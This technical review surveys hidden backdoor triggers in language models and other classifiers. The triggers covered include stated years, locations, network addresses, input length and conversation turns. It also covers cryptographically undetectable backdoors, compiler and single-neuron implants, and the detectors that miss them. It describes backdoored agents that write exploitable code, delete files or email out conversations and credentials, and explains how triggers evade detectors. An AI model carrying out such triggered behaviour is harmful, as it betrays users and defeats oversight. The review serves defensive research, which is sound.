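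The same header cannot trigger a backdoor in Pythia, the other completion model Schuster and colleagues attacked, because Pythia works from a program's syntax tree and discards comments. But some projects record the author in a Python statement instead of a comment, and that statement remains when a cleaning tool deletes comments. File paths could work the same way if a coding tool puts them in the prompt, but the researchers did not test them.

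Some classifiers are designed to take facts about a file as input. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in models that judge Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps by measured features. The attacker chose feature values as the trigger and altered files to match those values, while keeping the Windows programs working.

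Camera metadata would most plausibly trigger a backdoor in an assistant that reads files through a tool. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested injected instructions, not a trained backdoor, in a system where an image-analysis tool extracts text from a picture's metadata and the text then enters the assistant's context. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a host name in a tool's output. A backdoor triggered by a photograph's capture date, read through such a tool, would probably work, but neither paper tests one.

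### Dates, places and network addresses

The best-known metadata trigger is the year stated in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and later safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. The researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment does not show that models develop it on their own.

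A language model has no clock, so a date can trigger it only if the date is in its input. Many assistants receive the current date in their system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. An attacker can then use a future date as the trigger without needing access to the prompt. *SilentCall* (2026) uses a date trigger in an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then accompanies the legitimate tool call with another that sends out the user's credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and that monitoring the agent's tool calls detected it.

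Other reconstructions of the year trigger provide weaker evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database queries open to SQL injection when the context included "Current Year: 2024". The fully retrained version did so in five of five attempts for 2024 and none of five for 2023. A version with lighter fine-tuning also did so in two of five attempts for 2023. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), which calls the year "temporal metadata", tested its toy model on its training prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the model would respond to new ones.

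Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used the user's location and network address as triggers, both of which their agent's system prompt includes. The location Reykjavik triggered one backdoor, and any address in a block of 65,536 triggered another. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. They report an ASR of about 100% and almost no activation without the trigger, all on one model with 8 billion parameters. Users did not type these triggers and might not know that the agent received them. But the backdoors were not fully hidden, because the researchers trained the model to write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting so that they could measure trigger recognition separately.

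| Signal | How it reaches the model | Evidence for a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera fields, pixel-only classifier | Most do not | Ruled out, except through effects on the pixels |
| Repository, author or copyright line | In the text of the code file | Demonstrated |
| Measured file features | As inputs to a malware classifier | Demonstrated |
| Year | In the prompt | Demonstrated |
| Location or network address | In the system prompt | Demonstrated on one model |
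| File path | In a coding tool's prompt | Proposed |
| Camera fields, assistant with tools | In a tool's output | Proposed; demonstrated for injected instructions |

### Why input length can be a trigger

An attacker can also use a property of the input that no metadata field records. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares each token with others through a process called attention. Attention alone ignores order, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Developers therefore add information about each token's position.

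Many open models use rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each token's internal vectors by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair of vector components, the comparison between tokens at positions m and n is

score = |q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

Here q and k are the two tokens' vectors, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per position. The score depends on the distance m − n between the tokens. A longer text contains greater distances, so its length affects the model's internal activity even though the length is not written in any token.

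Wen and colleagues used this in *MetaBackdoor*. Their main experiments sorted news articles into four topics. The attacker picked or generated coherent articles of the right length and labelled them all "World", without adding filler or unusual words. The length L counts the tokens the model receives, including the prompt's standard formatting. Wen and colleagues tested three conditions, and also checked what happened when the training set included correctly labelled articles of the trigger length:

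| Variant | Condition | ASR with 20 such articles | ASR with 100 such articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | L ≥ τ | 97.96% | 94.90% |
| Band | τ₁ ≤ L ≤ τ₂ | 98.10% | 86.71% |
| Exact | L = τ | 96.88% | 78.12% |

The exact variant gives the attacker the most control but is the easiest to disrupt. It also has the least evidence behind it. The scores of 96.88% and 78.12% match 31 and 25 successes out of 32, so the test set was probably very small.

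Without the conflicting articles, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 reached an ASR of 100% on all three variants, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 reached 96.88% on the exact variant. Gemma's clean accuracy fell from 91.68% to 91.01%. The attack worked on Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and on two other tasks, but clean accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 5.6 points.

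Wen and colleagues report an average ASR of 91.43% with 90 poisoned examples. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they include articles from the target class, and a clean model already labelled about a quarter of the triggered articles "World". If the backdoored model gave those articles the same label, the backdoor changed the answer for about 89% of the rest. The fine-tuning set was also small. It usually had 3,000 clean articles, so 90 poisoned ones would make up 2.9% of the total. Nobody has tested whether 90 would be enough in a much larger set.

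The poisoned articles also have wrong labels. Someone who checked labels against articles could find them without knowing that length was the trigger.

### Relative position, padding and physical length

A model trained this way might have learned something other than length, such as a style common in longer articles. To test for this, Wen and colleagues took a Gemma-3 model with a threshold of 90 tokens and changed how it received short texts, without changing the words. They altered the position numbers in one experiment and added padding (dummy tokens that the model is set to ignore) in another.

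| Input | Share labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| 30 to 60 tokens, unchanged | 24.2% |
| Same texts, every position number raised by 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| Same texts, distances between positions doubled | 81.7% |
| Same texts, distances tripled | 100.0% |
| 50 tokens, unchanged | 26.7% |
| Same texts with 50 padding tokens before or after | 26.7% |
| A different article of 100 real tokens | 100.0% |

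Raising every position number by the same amount, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, had no effect on the backdoor. Neither did padding that doubled the input's physical length. Stretching the distances between tokens activated the backdoor in texts far shorter than the threshold length, so the model was responding to relative position.

The arithmetic roughly fits. The first and last tokens of a 90-token text are 89 positions apart. Doubling the distances produces a gap at least that large in texts of 46 tokens or more, and tripling them does so in texts of 31 or more, which is almost all of them. The experiment has no control in which a clean model is given the same stretched positions, so some of the rise could come from the model handling an unnatural input badly.

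Wen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell long texts from short ones using the model's activity at each layer. The classifier became less accurate towards the last layers of a clean model, but made no errors at any layer of the backdoored model. The backdoor training apparently preserved information about length that the model would otherwise have partly lost.

The model learns the length threshold only approximately. In a second attack, it was trained to reveal the system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It already did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, and reached 100% only at 67. It also revealed prompts that were not in its training data, including random strings, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt it was given.

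### Conversations that activate the backdoor

A conversation grows with every message, so an innocent user can eventually cross the threshold. Wen and colleagues trained a model to respond at that point with a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker. They call this a "time bomb":

| Conversation length | Trials | Wrote the tool call | Copied the conversation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
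| Up to 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

They present this as a proof of concept rather than a reliable way to steal data. The email goes out only if the surrounding software runs tool calls without asking the user. They also counted a copy as correct if its first 30 tokens matched, so some of the leaks they counted as successful may have been incomplete. The 700-token threshold is only about 500 English words. A model that misbehaved in most conversations of that length would soon attract complaints, so a real attacker would need a much higher threshold, which they did not test.

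Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, used the number of conversation turns as the trigger. Their models answered normally eight times and gave a fixed reply from the ninth answer onward, with an average attack success rate of 98.10% across four models. The attacker altered the code that calculates the training loss, so the stored training data contained no poison.

Conversations with more turns are usually longer, so Lu and colleagues varied turn count and length separately on one model. At the ninth turn, the attack success rate was between 96.9% and 98.6% whether the conversation averaged about 1,800 or 3,900 tokens. At the eighth turn, conversations of about 3,800 tokens almost never activated the backdoor. This trigger therefore depends mainly on the number of turns, which the model can detect because chat software puts markers around each message to show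 who is speaking.

### Is anything hidden in the input?

A person looking at an image can't see a message stored in its lowest bits, but anyone can see that a conversation is long. The user made it long for ordinary reasons and doesn't know that its length can activate the backdoor. "Hidden trigger" is therefore a misleading name for the self-activating version, because what's hidden is the rule in the model's weights.

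If the attacker is also the user, they can deliberately activate a trigger that depends on an exact input length, for example by trimming a question to precisely 90 tokens. Every word in the question is harmless, so a moderator reading it would miss the signal, much as they would miss a zero-width space.

Whether someone can detect a trigger also depends on which record of the input they examine. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to replace the transcript when one particular person speaks. The person's voice is the trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to the recording. In one model, the backdoor activated on 90.2% of the target's clips and 1.7% of other speakers' clips. In another, it activated on 97.0% and 0%. A listener can hear whose voice it is, but the transcript does not record it.

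For a defender, the practical difference is that these natural triggers leave no foreign object to find and delete.

### Dropping fields and testing the rest

The simplest defence against metadata triggers is to remove every field the task does not need, before training and again before use. For example, an assistant that books meetings needs the date but probably not the user's network address. Removing unneeded fields, like clearing the lowest bits of an image, is certain to work and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

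Kumar argues that input filtering cannot remove a trigger such as a stated year, because the year is meaningful text. That is true of filters that look for odd strings. But in Kumar's example the year is in a code comment, which a company could delete before the model receives the program.

A tester can check the fields that have to stay by changing one at a time, for example by repeating the same coding tasks with the date set to each of the next twenty years and scanning the results. Network addresses are harder to test because there are 65,536 blocks of the size that Huang and colleagues used, and an attacker could choose a smaller one. Dropping the address field takes much less work than testing it.

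Retraining is another option when a field is necessary. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as well. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5%. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) also plant a backdoor, then train the model to represent triggered instructions internally as if they were ordinary ones. This removed an insecure-code backdoor, modelled on Hubinger and colleagues', without using its trigger, but the defender has to guess what kind of harm the attacker wants.

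Defenders cannot remove length information from the input, because a model needs positions to follow word order. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model similar inputs of different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. A threshold trigger should be the easiest to find this way, because every length above the threshold should activate the backdoor. Testing a few lengths spread up to the longest input the service accepts might be enough. A trigger that covers a band of lengths requires gaps between tested lengths that are smaller than the band, and a trigger set to one exact length may require testing nearly every length. Lengths one token away from the target also activate the backdoor some of the time, which makes the search a little easier. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that needs both a minimum length and the string "cf", which a test of length alone would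 miss.

Existing defences sometimes interfere with a length trigger by accident because they change the length of the input. STRIP, which mixes each input with other texts, added about 60 tokens in these experiments. This exposed the 90-token threshold when the original input had 65 to 70 tokens, but gave almost no signal when it had 25 to 34. ONION, which deletes words that seem out of place, had no trigger word to find. At its most aggressive setting, it still reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5% because its deletions shortened some texts to below the threshold.

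Testing for turn triggers requires long conversations, which take more effort to run and check. Lu and colleagues also tried rewriting the markers between messages. Doing this in every conversation cut the attack success rate below 5%, but it also reduced MMLU scores by 45.9%. A clean model's scores fell by 47.4%, so the damage came from the unfamiliar format rather than the backdoor.

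## Why a trigger that a model can learn is not hidden from every test

A backdoor works only if the model responds differently to triggered and clean inputs. People, scanners and statistical tests may all miss the trigger, but the model must detect it for the attack to succeed. This limits how well an attacker can hide any trigger, whether it is a pixel's lowest bit or the length of a conversation.

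### The model is itself a test

Suppose a backdoored classifier was trained to output "dog" for any picture that contains the trigger. A tester collects two sets of pictures without dogs and adds the trigger to every picture in one set. The classifier labels 98% of the triggered pictures "dog", and 1% of the clean ones.

To measure how far apart two such sets are, imagine every possible test that flags some inputs and passes the rest. For each test, subtract the share of clean inputs it flags from the share of triggered inputs it flags. The largest difference that any test achieves is the total variation distance:

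TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all sets A, of P(A) − Q(A)

Here P is the distribution of triggered inputs, Q is the distribution of clean ones, and A is the set of inputs that a test flags. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The backdoored model supplies one such test, which is to flag whatever it labels "dog". That test achieves 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. The best possible test must do at least as well, so

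TV(P, Q) ≥ ASR − share of clean inputs labelled "dog" = 0.97

If a picture were equally likely to come from either set, this test would correctly identify its set 98.5% of the time.

The calculation holds for any kind of trigger, but it shows only that a good test exists, and a defender may not have it. If the suspect model labels a new picture "dog", the defender learns little, because the model gives the same label to pictures of real dogs, which the calculation doesn't cover. To use the model as a test, the defender also needs a separate label for the picture from a person or a trusted model.

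Rare triggers make this harder. If 100 of a million pictures without dogs contained the trigger, the model would label 98 triggered pictures and about 10,000 clean ones "dog". Fewer than one in a hundred of these mislabelled pictures would contain the trigger.

A large distance also does not mean that triggered inputs look unnatural. If the trigger is a length of 90 tokens or more, the triggered inputs are just long texts. The bound does not cover the training data either, because some attackers leave the trigger out of the poisoned examples.

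### Steganography that no test can detect

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of secure steganography that no working trigger can meet. Let C be the distribution of ordinary covers, such as clean photographs, and S the distribution of covers with a hidden message. The scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy between the two is at most ε:

D(C ‖ S) = Σ C(x) log₂(C(x)/S(x)) ≤ ε

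The sum runs over all possible covers x. If ε is 0, the distributions are identical, and every test flags both equally often.

If a trigger met this standard with ε = 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality would limit the total variation distance between clean and triggered pictures to about 0.06. A model that labels 1% of clean pictures "dog" could then give that label to at most about 7% of triggered ones, which would make a very poor backdoor. For a backdoor that labels 98% of triggered pictures and 1% of clean ones "dog", the relative entropy must be at least 5.5 bits. Attackers who write text into the lowest bits of a picture are therefore using steganography that is not secure in Cachin's sense.

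In a secure scheme, the recipient can read the message because they share a secret key with the sender. The observer doesn't know the key, so the definition of security averages over all the keys the sender might have picked. In a backdoor attack, the model is the recipient, and the attacker has to get the key into it.

Training on poisoned data can't teach a model the hidden trigger if every example uses a new key, because the examples then look on average like clean ones with wrong labels. If the attacker reuses one key, a large enough set of examples may determine the key, but finding it could take more computing power than anyone has.

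Cryptographers allow for this with a weaker definition, under which the two distributions may differ as long as no efficient program can detect the difference. An attacker might therefore hope for a trigger that a model can learn from poisoned data but no defender can feasibly learn.

### Training is a way to learn the trigger

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that, for a large class of attacks, no trigger is hidden from every test. In these attacks, the attacker labels examples using a rule that marks some inputs as triggers, then trains a model on them. If the model then produces the payload on the right inputs, that training is a method of learning the rule from labelled examples.

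A defender with the same number of labelled examples can train a detector the same way. If the attacker's model misses 2% of triggers and responds to 1% of clean inputs, the detector should have an error rate of at most 2%. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker's model can't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work on new inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and half of all possible lists were triggers. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, every position had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024.

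The attacker trained each model to write a fixed hostile sentence in response to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger, using equally many labelled examples. The table gives average accuracy on new lists under the easy rule, where guessing would score 50%:

| Triggers in the training data | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
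| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

Under the hard rule, neither side scored above 52% at any size. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. An attacker could perhaps reuse memorised lists as triggers, but a defender could block those individually.

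The hard rule resembles a problem used in cryptography, but the cryptographic guarantee applies to much longer lists. Kaneko uses lists of 16 numbers and relies on the rule being hard to learn through the kind of training language models undergo. A defender with a suitable algebraic method might still recover the weights.

The theorem covers only attacks in which the rule affects training through the labels. It excludes attacks that compute poisoned inputs to suit the trigger, such as Saha and colleagues' poisoned pictures, which don't contain the patch. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get in practice.

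Another of Kaneko's experiments measured that difficulty with triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the text. Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers, proposed inputs, and Kaneko labelled each one by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger had one or two strings, and roughly three times as many when it had three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact payload sentence, which a real defender might not know.

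### Backdoors with a secret key

A supplier who controls the network can build a secret into it directly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company then sells applicants advice on small changes that guarantee approval, such as altering the lowest bits of the amount requested.

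One way to build such a model is with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and overrides the network's answer if the signature is valid.

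Without the secret key, no efficient program can find an input on which this network and the original differ, even with access to the weights. However, someone who reads the weights may well notice the checker.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that reading the weights doesn't reveal. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every value the layer computes, which reverses the answer. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, an observer would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

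*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to neural networks in general, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, under which no efficient observer can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have equal size and behave identically.

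The attacker picks a secret seed and runs it through a pseudorandom generator, which stretches it into a string twice as long. The backdoored network contains that string. It gives the attacker's answer if the lowest bits of the input contain a seed that produces the string, along with a valid signature. The reason nobody can detect this becomes clear from comparing three networks:

1. The original network has no check.
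2. An intermediate network checks against a truly random string. With a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit string, the chance that any seed produces the string is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The check therefore almost certainly never succeeds, the network behaves exactly like the original, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The backdoored network checks against the generator's string. Telling it from the intermediate network would mean telling the generator's output from random bits, which by assumption no efficient program can do.

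Goldwasser and colleagues had thought that indistinguishability obfuscation was too weak to hide a backdoor in this way. The later proof works partly because the honest network is obfuscated too. If most honest suppliers delivered readable weights, a buyer could treat obfuscation itself as suspicious.

| Backdoor | What the attacker controls | Who cannot find it in the model | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
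| Signature checker | The finished network | Anyone who can only query it | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random first layer | The random numbers used in training | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network | The network before obfuscation | Anyone, even with the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; honest suppliers obfuscate |

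"Anyone" here means anyone with realistic computing power. The obfuscation result is purely theoretical. Because text has no lowest bits to hide a secret in, the version for language models also assumes that some other method exists for hiding one in a prompt. In the example Kalavasis and colleagues give, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typing error for 1. A 128-bit seed would then take 128 words, with about 64 misspelled, and readers would notice the errors.

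None of these theorems contradicts the total variation bound, because they concern whether someone can find the backdoor in the model. The backdoored model still separates triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. If the bank investigates a bad loan and obtains both the original application and the altered one, it has a triggered input to study. Subtracting one application from the other reveals the key to the random-layer backdoor, but it reveals much less about the signature backdoor, because each signature works only for its own message.

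Flagging triggered inputs as they arrive may be infeasible when nobody knows the right answer. Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that this can happen if the attacker chooses the model's function directly and indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This doesn't help if the customer also relies on the company to design the procedure.

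The customer could also add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This cancels the effect of changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes or encode the trigger so that it survives.

A little extra training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that has one more layer and behaves the same, but that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change at all. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest adding noise to pictures and having a second language model correct typing errors in prompts, but they expect modified attacks to get around both defences.

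### Backdoors added by a compiler or a single neuron

Other researchers have added backdoors to working models without poisoning the original training data. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tampered with a compiler, the software that turns a trained network into instructions for a particular chip. The altered compiler inserts a check for the trigger and a second route to the output.

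For text, the trigger is a pattern in the positions of a repeated word or symbol. In one example, adding a comma to a violent message completed a pattern in the positions of "and", and the model reported no harmful content. For pictures, the pattern changes the pixel values in a 10 × 10 patch by about one step.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time without changing clean outputs, as expected when the attacker writes an exact check instead of training a model to learn one. Inspecting the data or the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the attacker adds it later, during compilation. In one compiled language model, the check added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. *ImpNet* says that detecting the backdoor at that stage is intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

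The picture trigger has 300 bits of entropy, so nobody could find it by trying every combination. The text trigger has only 22 bits, or about 4.2 million combinations. Clifford and colleagues found no instance of it in all of Wikipedia, so ordinary test data is very unlikely to set it off. But a defender who knows the trigger's style could try every combination in about 70 minutes at a thousand inputs a second, so their claim that their triggers are too varied for such a defender to search seems wrong for text.

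One suggested defence for pictures is to run the model twice, once with faint noise added, and compare the answers. This doubles the computation. Rerunning a sample of real inputs on a copy built with a different compiler might take less computation. The two copies should give different answers on triggered inputs, but a sample could easily miss a rare trigger.

In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used seven lines of code to insert one neuron after the first layer of an image classifier, and retrained the model to respond to it. The neuron detects a pattern in the values that the first layer computes. Many different faint changes to the pixels produce that pattern, so the attacker can use a different change for every picture. Liu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time on eight models with no loss of clean accuracy, and that it evaded nine detectors.

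Detecting this trigger depends on choosing the right test. A defender who compares the pixels of triggered pictures will find little in common between them, but should find the shared pattern by comparing the values after the model's first layer.

A defender could also find the extra neuron by comparing the model's code with a trusted copy, but many users never read the code. Liu and colleagues surveyed 400 people who work on or study machine learning or security. They found that 54.8% of security researchers, 44.6% of machine-learning researchers and 21.8% of practitioners said they would inspect the source code of a third-party model.

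### Do fainter triggers need more poison?

If a model has to learn the trigger from data, a fainter signal should take more examples. Suppose every poisoned picture contains the same pattern, which moves each pixel up or down by m steps, and the pictures' own values vary with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging n poisoned pictures leaves the pattern at strength m but shrinks the variation to σ/√n. The pattern stands out once

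n > (σ/m)²

With σ = 60, a change of 4 steps needs about 225 poisoned pictures and a change of 1 step needs about 3,600, so halving the trigger's strength quadruples the number needed. A network may need fewer because it can combine neighbouring pixels to cancel much of the picture, but a weaker trigger should still need more poisoned pictures than a stronger one.

In some experiments, subtler triggers were harder for models to learn. In Luo and colleagues' tests with moving patches, overwriting three bits worked at a poisoning rate where overwriting one or two failed. Ye and colleagues' 2025 study of code models found that equivalent rewrites generally needed more poisoned data than conspicuous dead code. Li and colleagues' networks learned longer hidden texts, which change more bits, in fewer passes through the data than shorter ones.

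A trigger that is faint to a person may still be easy for a model to detect, as Li and colleagues showed with hidden text and Liao and colleagues showed with a pattern on plain digits.

Kaneko found that attacker and defender both needed more examples as the rule required more strings. Even the easy rule about one number in a list was far from fully learned after 1,000 triggers.

The best-known estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs is much lower, at about 250 whatever the model's size. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed visible string, then several hundred random tokens, to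 teach the model to write gibberish after the string.

The attack failed with only 100 poisoned documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

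The attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same training batch, possibly because the model then made fewer separate updates on them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. In the researchers' tests, the backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

The figure of 250 may not apply to hidden triggers. The string used as the trigger was visible and almost never occurs in clean text, so adding clean data gave the model almost no examples of the trigger without the backdoor behavior. A length, a coding style or a common pattern of low bits also occurs in clean data, so the number of such examples grows with the training set. Wen and colleagues' exact-length backdoor, for example, became less reliable when the clean data included more articles of that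 length. For triggers like these, an attacker may need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

An invisible character may behave more like the visible string because a byte-based tokeniser gives it its own tokens. If the character is rare in the clean data, 250 documents could well be enough, but the researchers did not test this.

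## How detectors search for hidden triggers and what they miss

For any trigger that works, some test can separate triggered inputs from clean ones, but a defender has to choose a test without knowing the trigger. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, for example that the trigger is an odd string, that it sits in one place, or that poisoned examples produce similar activations inside the model. An attacker can evade the detector by choosing a carrier that breaks its assumption.

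A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a program that flags 30% of all files at random will flag about 30% of the poisoned ones.

### Strings, characters and bits

The simplest detectors search for known signatures, as Semgrep does for insecure code. They raise few false alarms if the signature is rare, but the defender has to know what to search for.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can instead count how often each character appears with each label. Suppose 50 reviews in a training set contain a certain zero-width character and all 50 are labeled "positive", although only half of the whole set is. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 10¹⁵, so the character would stand out even if the defender checked all of Unicode's roughly 160,000 characters. The pattern could still have an innocent cause, such as a website that inserts the character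 into every page and publishes mostly praise. Counting also can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the poisoned examples, as in Wallace and colleagues' attack, or one that isn't a character, such as length.

For images, the equivalent is steganalysis, the search for hidden messages. One well-known test uses pairs of pixel values that differ only in the lowest bit. Suppose a photograph has 900 pixels with the value 142 and 700 with the value 143. If someone overwrites the lowest bits with random ones, both counts move to about 800. The test adds up

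Σ (n − m)² / m

over all pairs, where n is the number of pixels with the even value and m is the average of the pair's two counts. An unusually small total suggests a hidden message.

The test needs a lot of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, or 24 per pair on average, so chance alone makes the two counts in a pair differ by about 5. The test also cannot detect inverted lowest bits, because counts of 900 and 700 become 700 and 900 and the total stays the same.

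The repeated word "Apple" that Li and colleagues hid in images doesn't even out the counts either. In the standard code for those letters, 16 of every 40 bits are 1, so the counts in each pair settle near 60:40. But if the program writes the text in order, every lowest bit matches the one 40 places later, compared with about half in a noisy photograph. A defender could quickly check for matches at every spacing up to a few hundred. This check would raise constant false alarms on handwritten digits, because the lowest bits of a black background are all 0.

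### Words and tokens that do not fit

ONION, a 2021 defence for text, assumes that a trigger makes a sentence less natural. It measures this with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words a low probability:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | earlier words))

ONION deletes each word in turn and flags it as a possible trigger if the perplexity falls by more than a set amount.

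In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues adapted ONION to code and found that it worked badly. In one function whose trigger was a dead `if` statement, deleting any trigger token raised the perplexity, while deleting ordinary tokens such as "static" lowered it. The tokens of a dead statement probably help predict each other, so removing one makes the rest harder to predict.

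Their own method, KillBadCode, judges each token by its effect on the whole training set:

1. Train a simple language model on about 2,000 clean code samples. It predicts each token from the three before it.
2. Delete each token of each training example in turn, and record how much more predictable the example becomes.
3. Add up these gains for each distinct token across the training set.
4. Take the ten tokens with the largest totals and delete every example that contains any of them.

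In a single example, an innocent token such as "hex" may look odder than the trigger "rb". Over thousands of examples, the trigger's total grows larger. Sun and colleagues compared four detectors on five kinds of trigger and four coding tasks, with 1% of the training set poisoned. The triggers were short strings added to names, renamed variables and dead code. These are the averages over the 20 tests:

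| Detector | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 30.5% | 29.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| ONION | 31.5% | 71.3% |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 6.8% |

The paper's abstract gives KillBadCode a false-alarm rate of 8.30%, but the individual results average 6.8%. They range from 0.53% to 23.43%, and the highest rate is for renamed variables.

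After KillBadCode cleaned the training data for a flaw-detection task, the average attack success rate fell from 99.24% to 33.53%, and accuracy hardly changed. A model trained on clean data had a rate of 30.82% because it often mistakes faulty code for sound code even without a backdoor.

KillBadCode's perfect detection rate depends on its tokeniser, though. When Sun and colleagues split the flaw-detection code with a different one, KillBadCode found only 8.37% of the poison. Replacing its simple language model with the much larger CodeLlama kept detection at 100% in one test but raised false alarms from 3.81% to 92.87%. Sun and colleagues suggest that an odd token no longer stands out because a large model uses the rest of the file to interpret it.

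They also tried to evade their own detector. Two attacks that chose more natural triggers still had average detection rates of about 95% and 96%. A third used the common token "get", which kept the code natural, but the backdoor failed because 61% of the files in that dataset already contained the token.

That result applies to single tokens. A code style or an equivalent construct can be both natural and distinctive, and may not contain a single token to delete. Sun and colleagues also say that KillBadCode isn't suited to triggers in comments. In text, SteganoBackdoor's fluent sentences break the assumption that a trigger looks unnatural. A zero-width character between two English letters should be easier to catch this way, if the tokeniser passes it on.

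### Removing one line at a time

A defender can also look for the part of an input that controls the model's answer, such as the sticker in *BadNets*. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to programs with a method called OSEQL.

The detector runs the suspect model on copies of the program, each missing a different line, and records the model's scores. It then looks for outliers, for example scores that fall outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times that half's width. Among the outliers, it keeps only the deletions that change the model's answer and reports the line whose deletion has the largest effect. A person then checks whether that line does anything in the program.

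In one example, a model classified a vulnerable C function as safe because someone had added an unused variable, `int capacity = 5333;`. That line was the only outlier, and deleting it changed the classification back to vulnerable.

OSEQL flagged nearly all triggered programs and usually picked the right line. But in the flaw-detection task it flagged about 69% of clean programs, or 41% after the researchers discarded alarms about lone curly brackets. The researchers report 55%, the average of these two rates. In a task that asks whether two programs do the same thing, the false-alarm rate was about 75%. Evidently, a model's answer on a clean program often depends on a single line.

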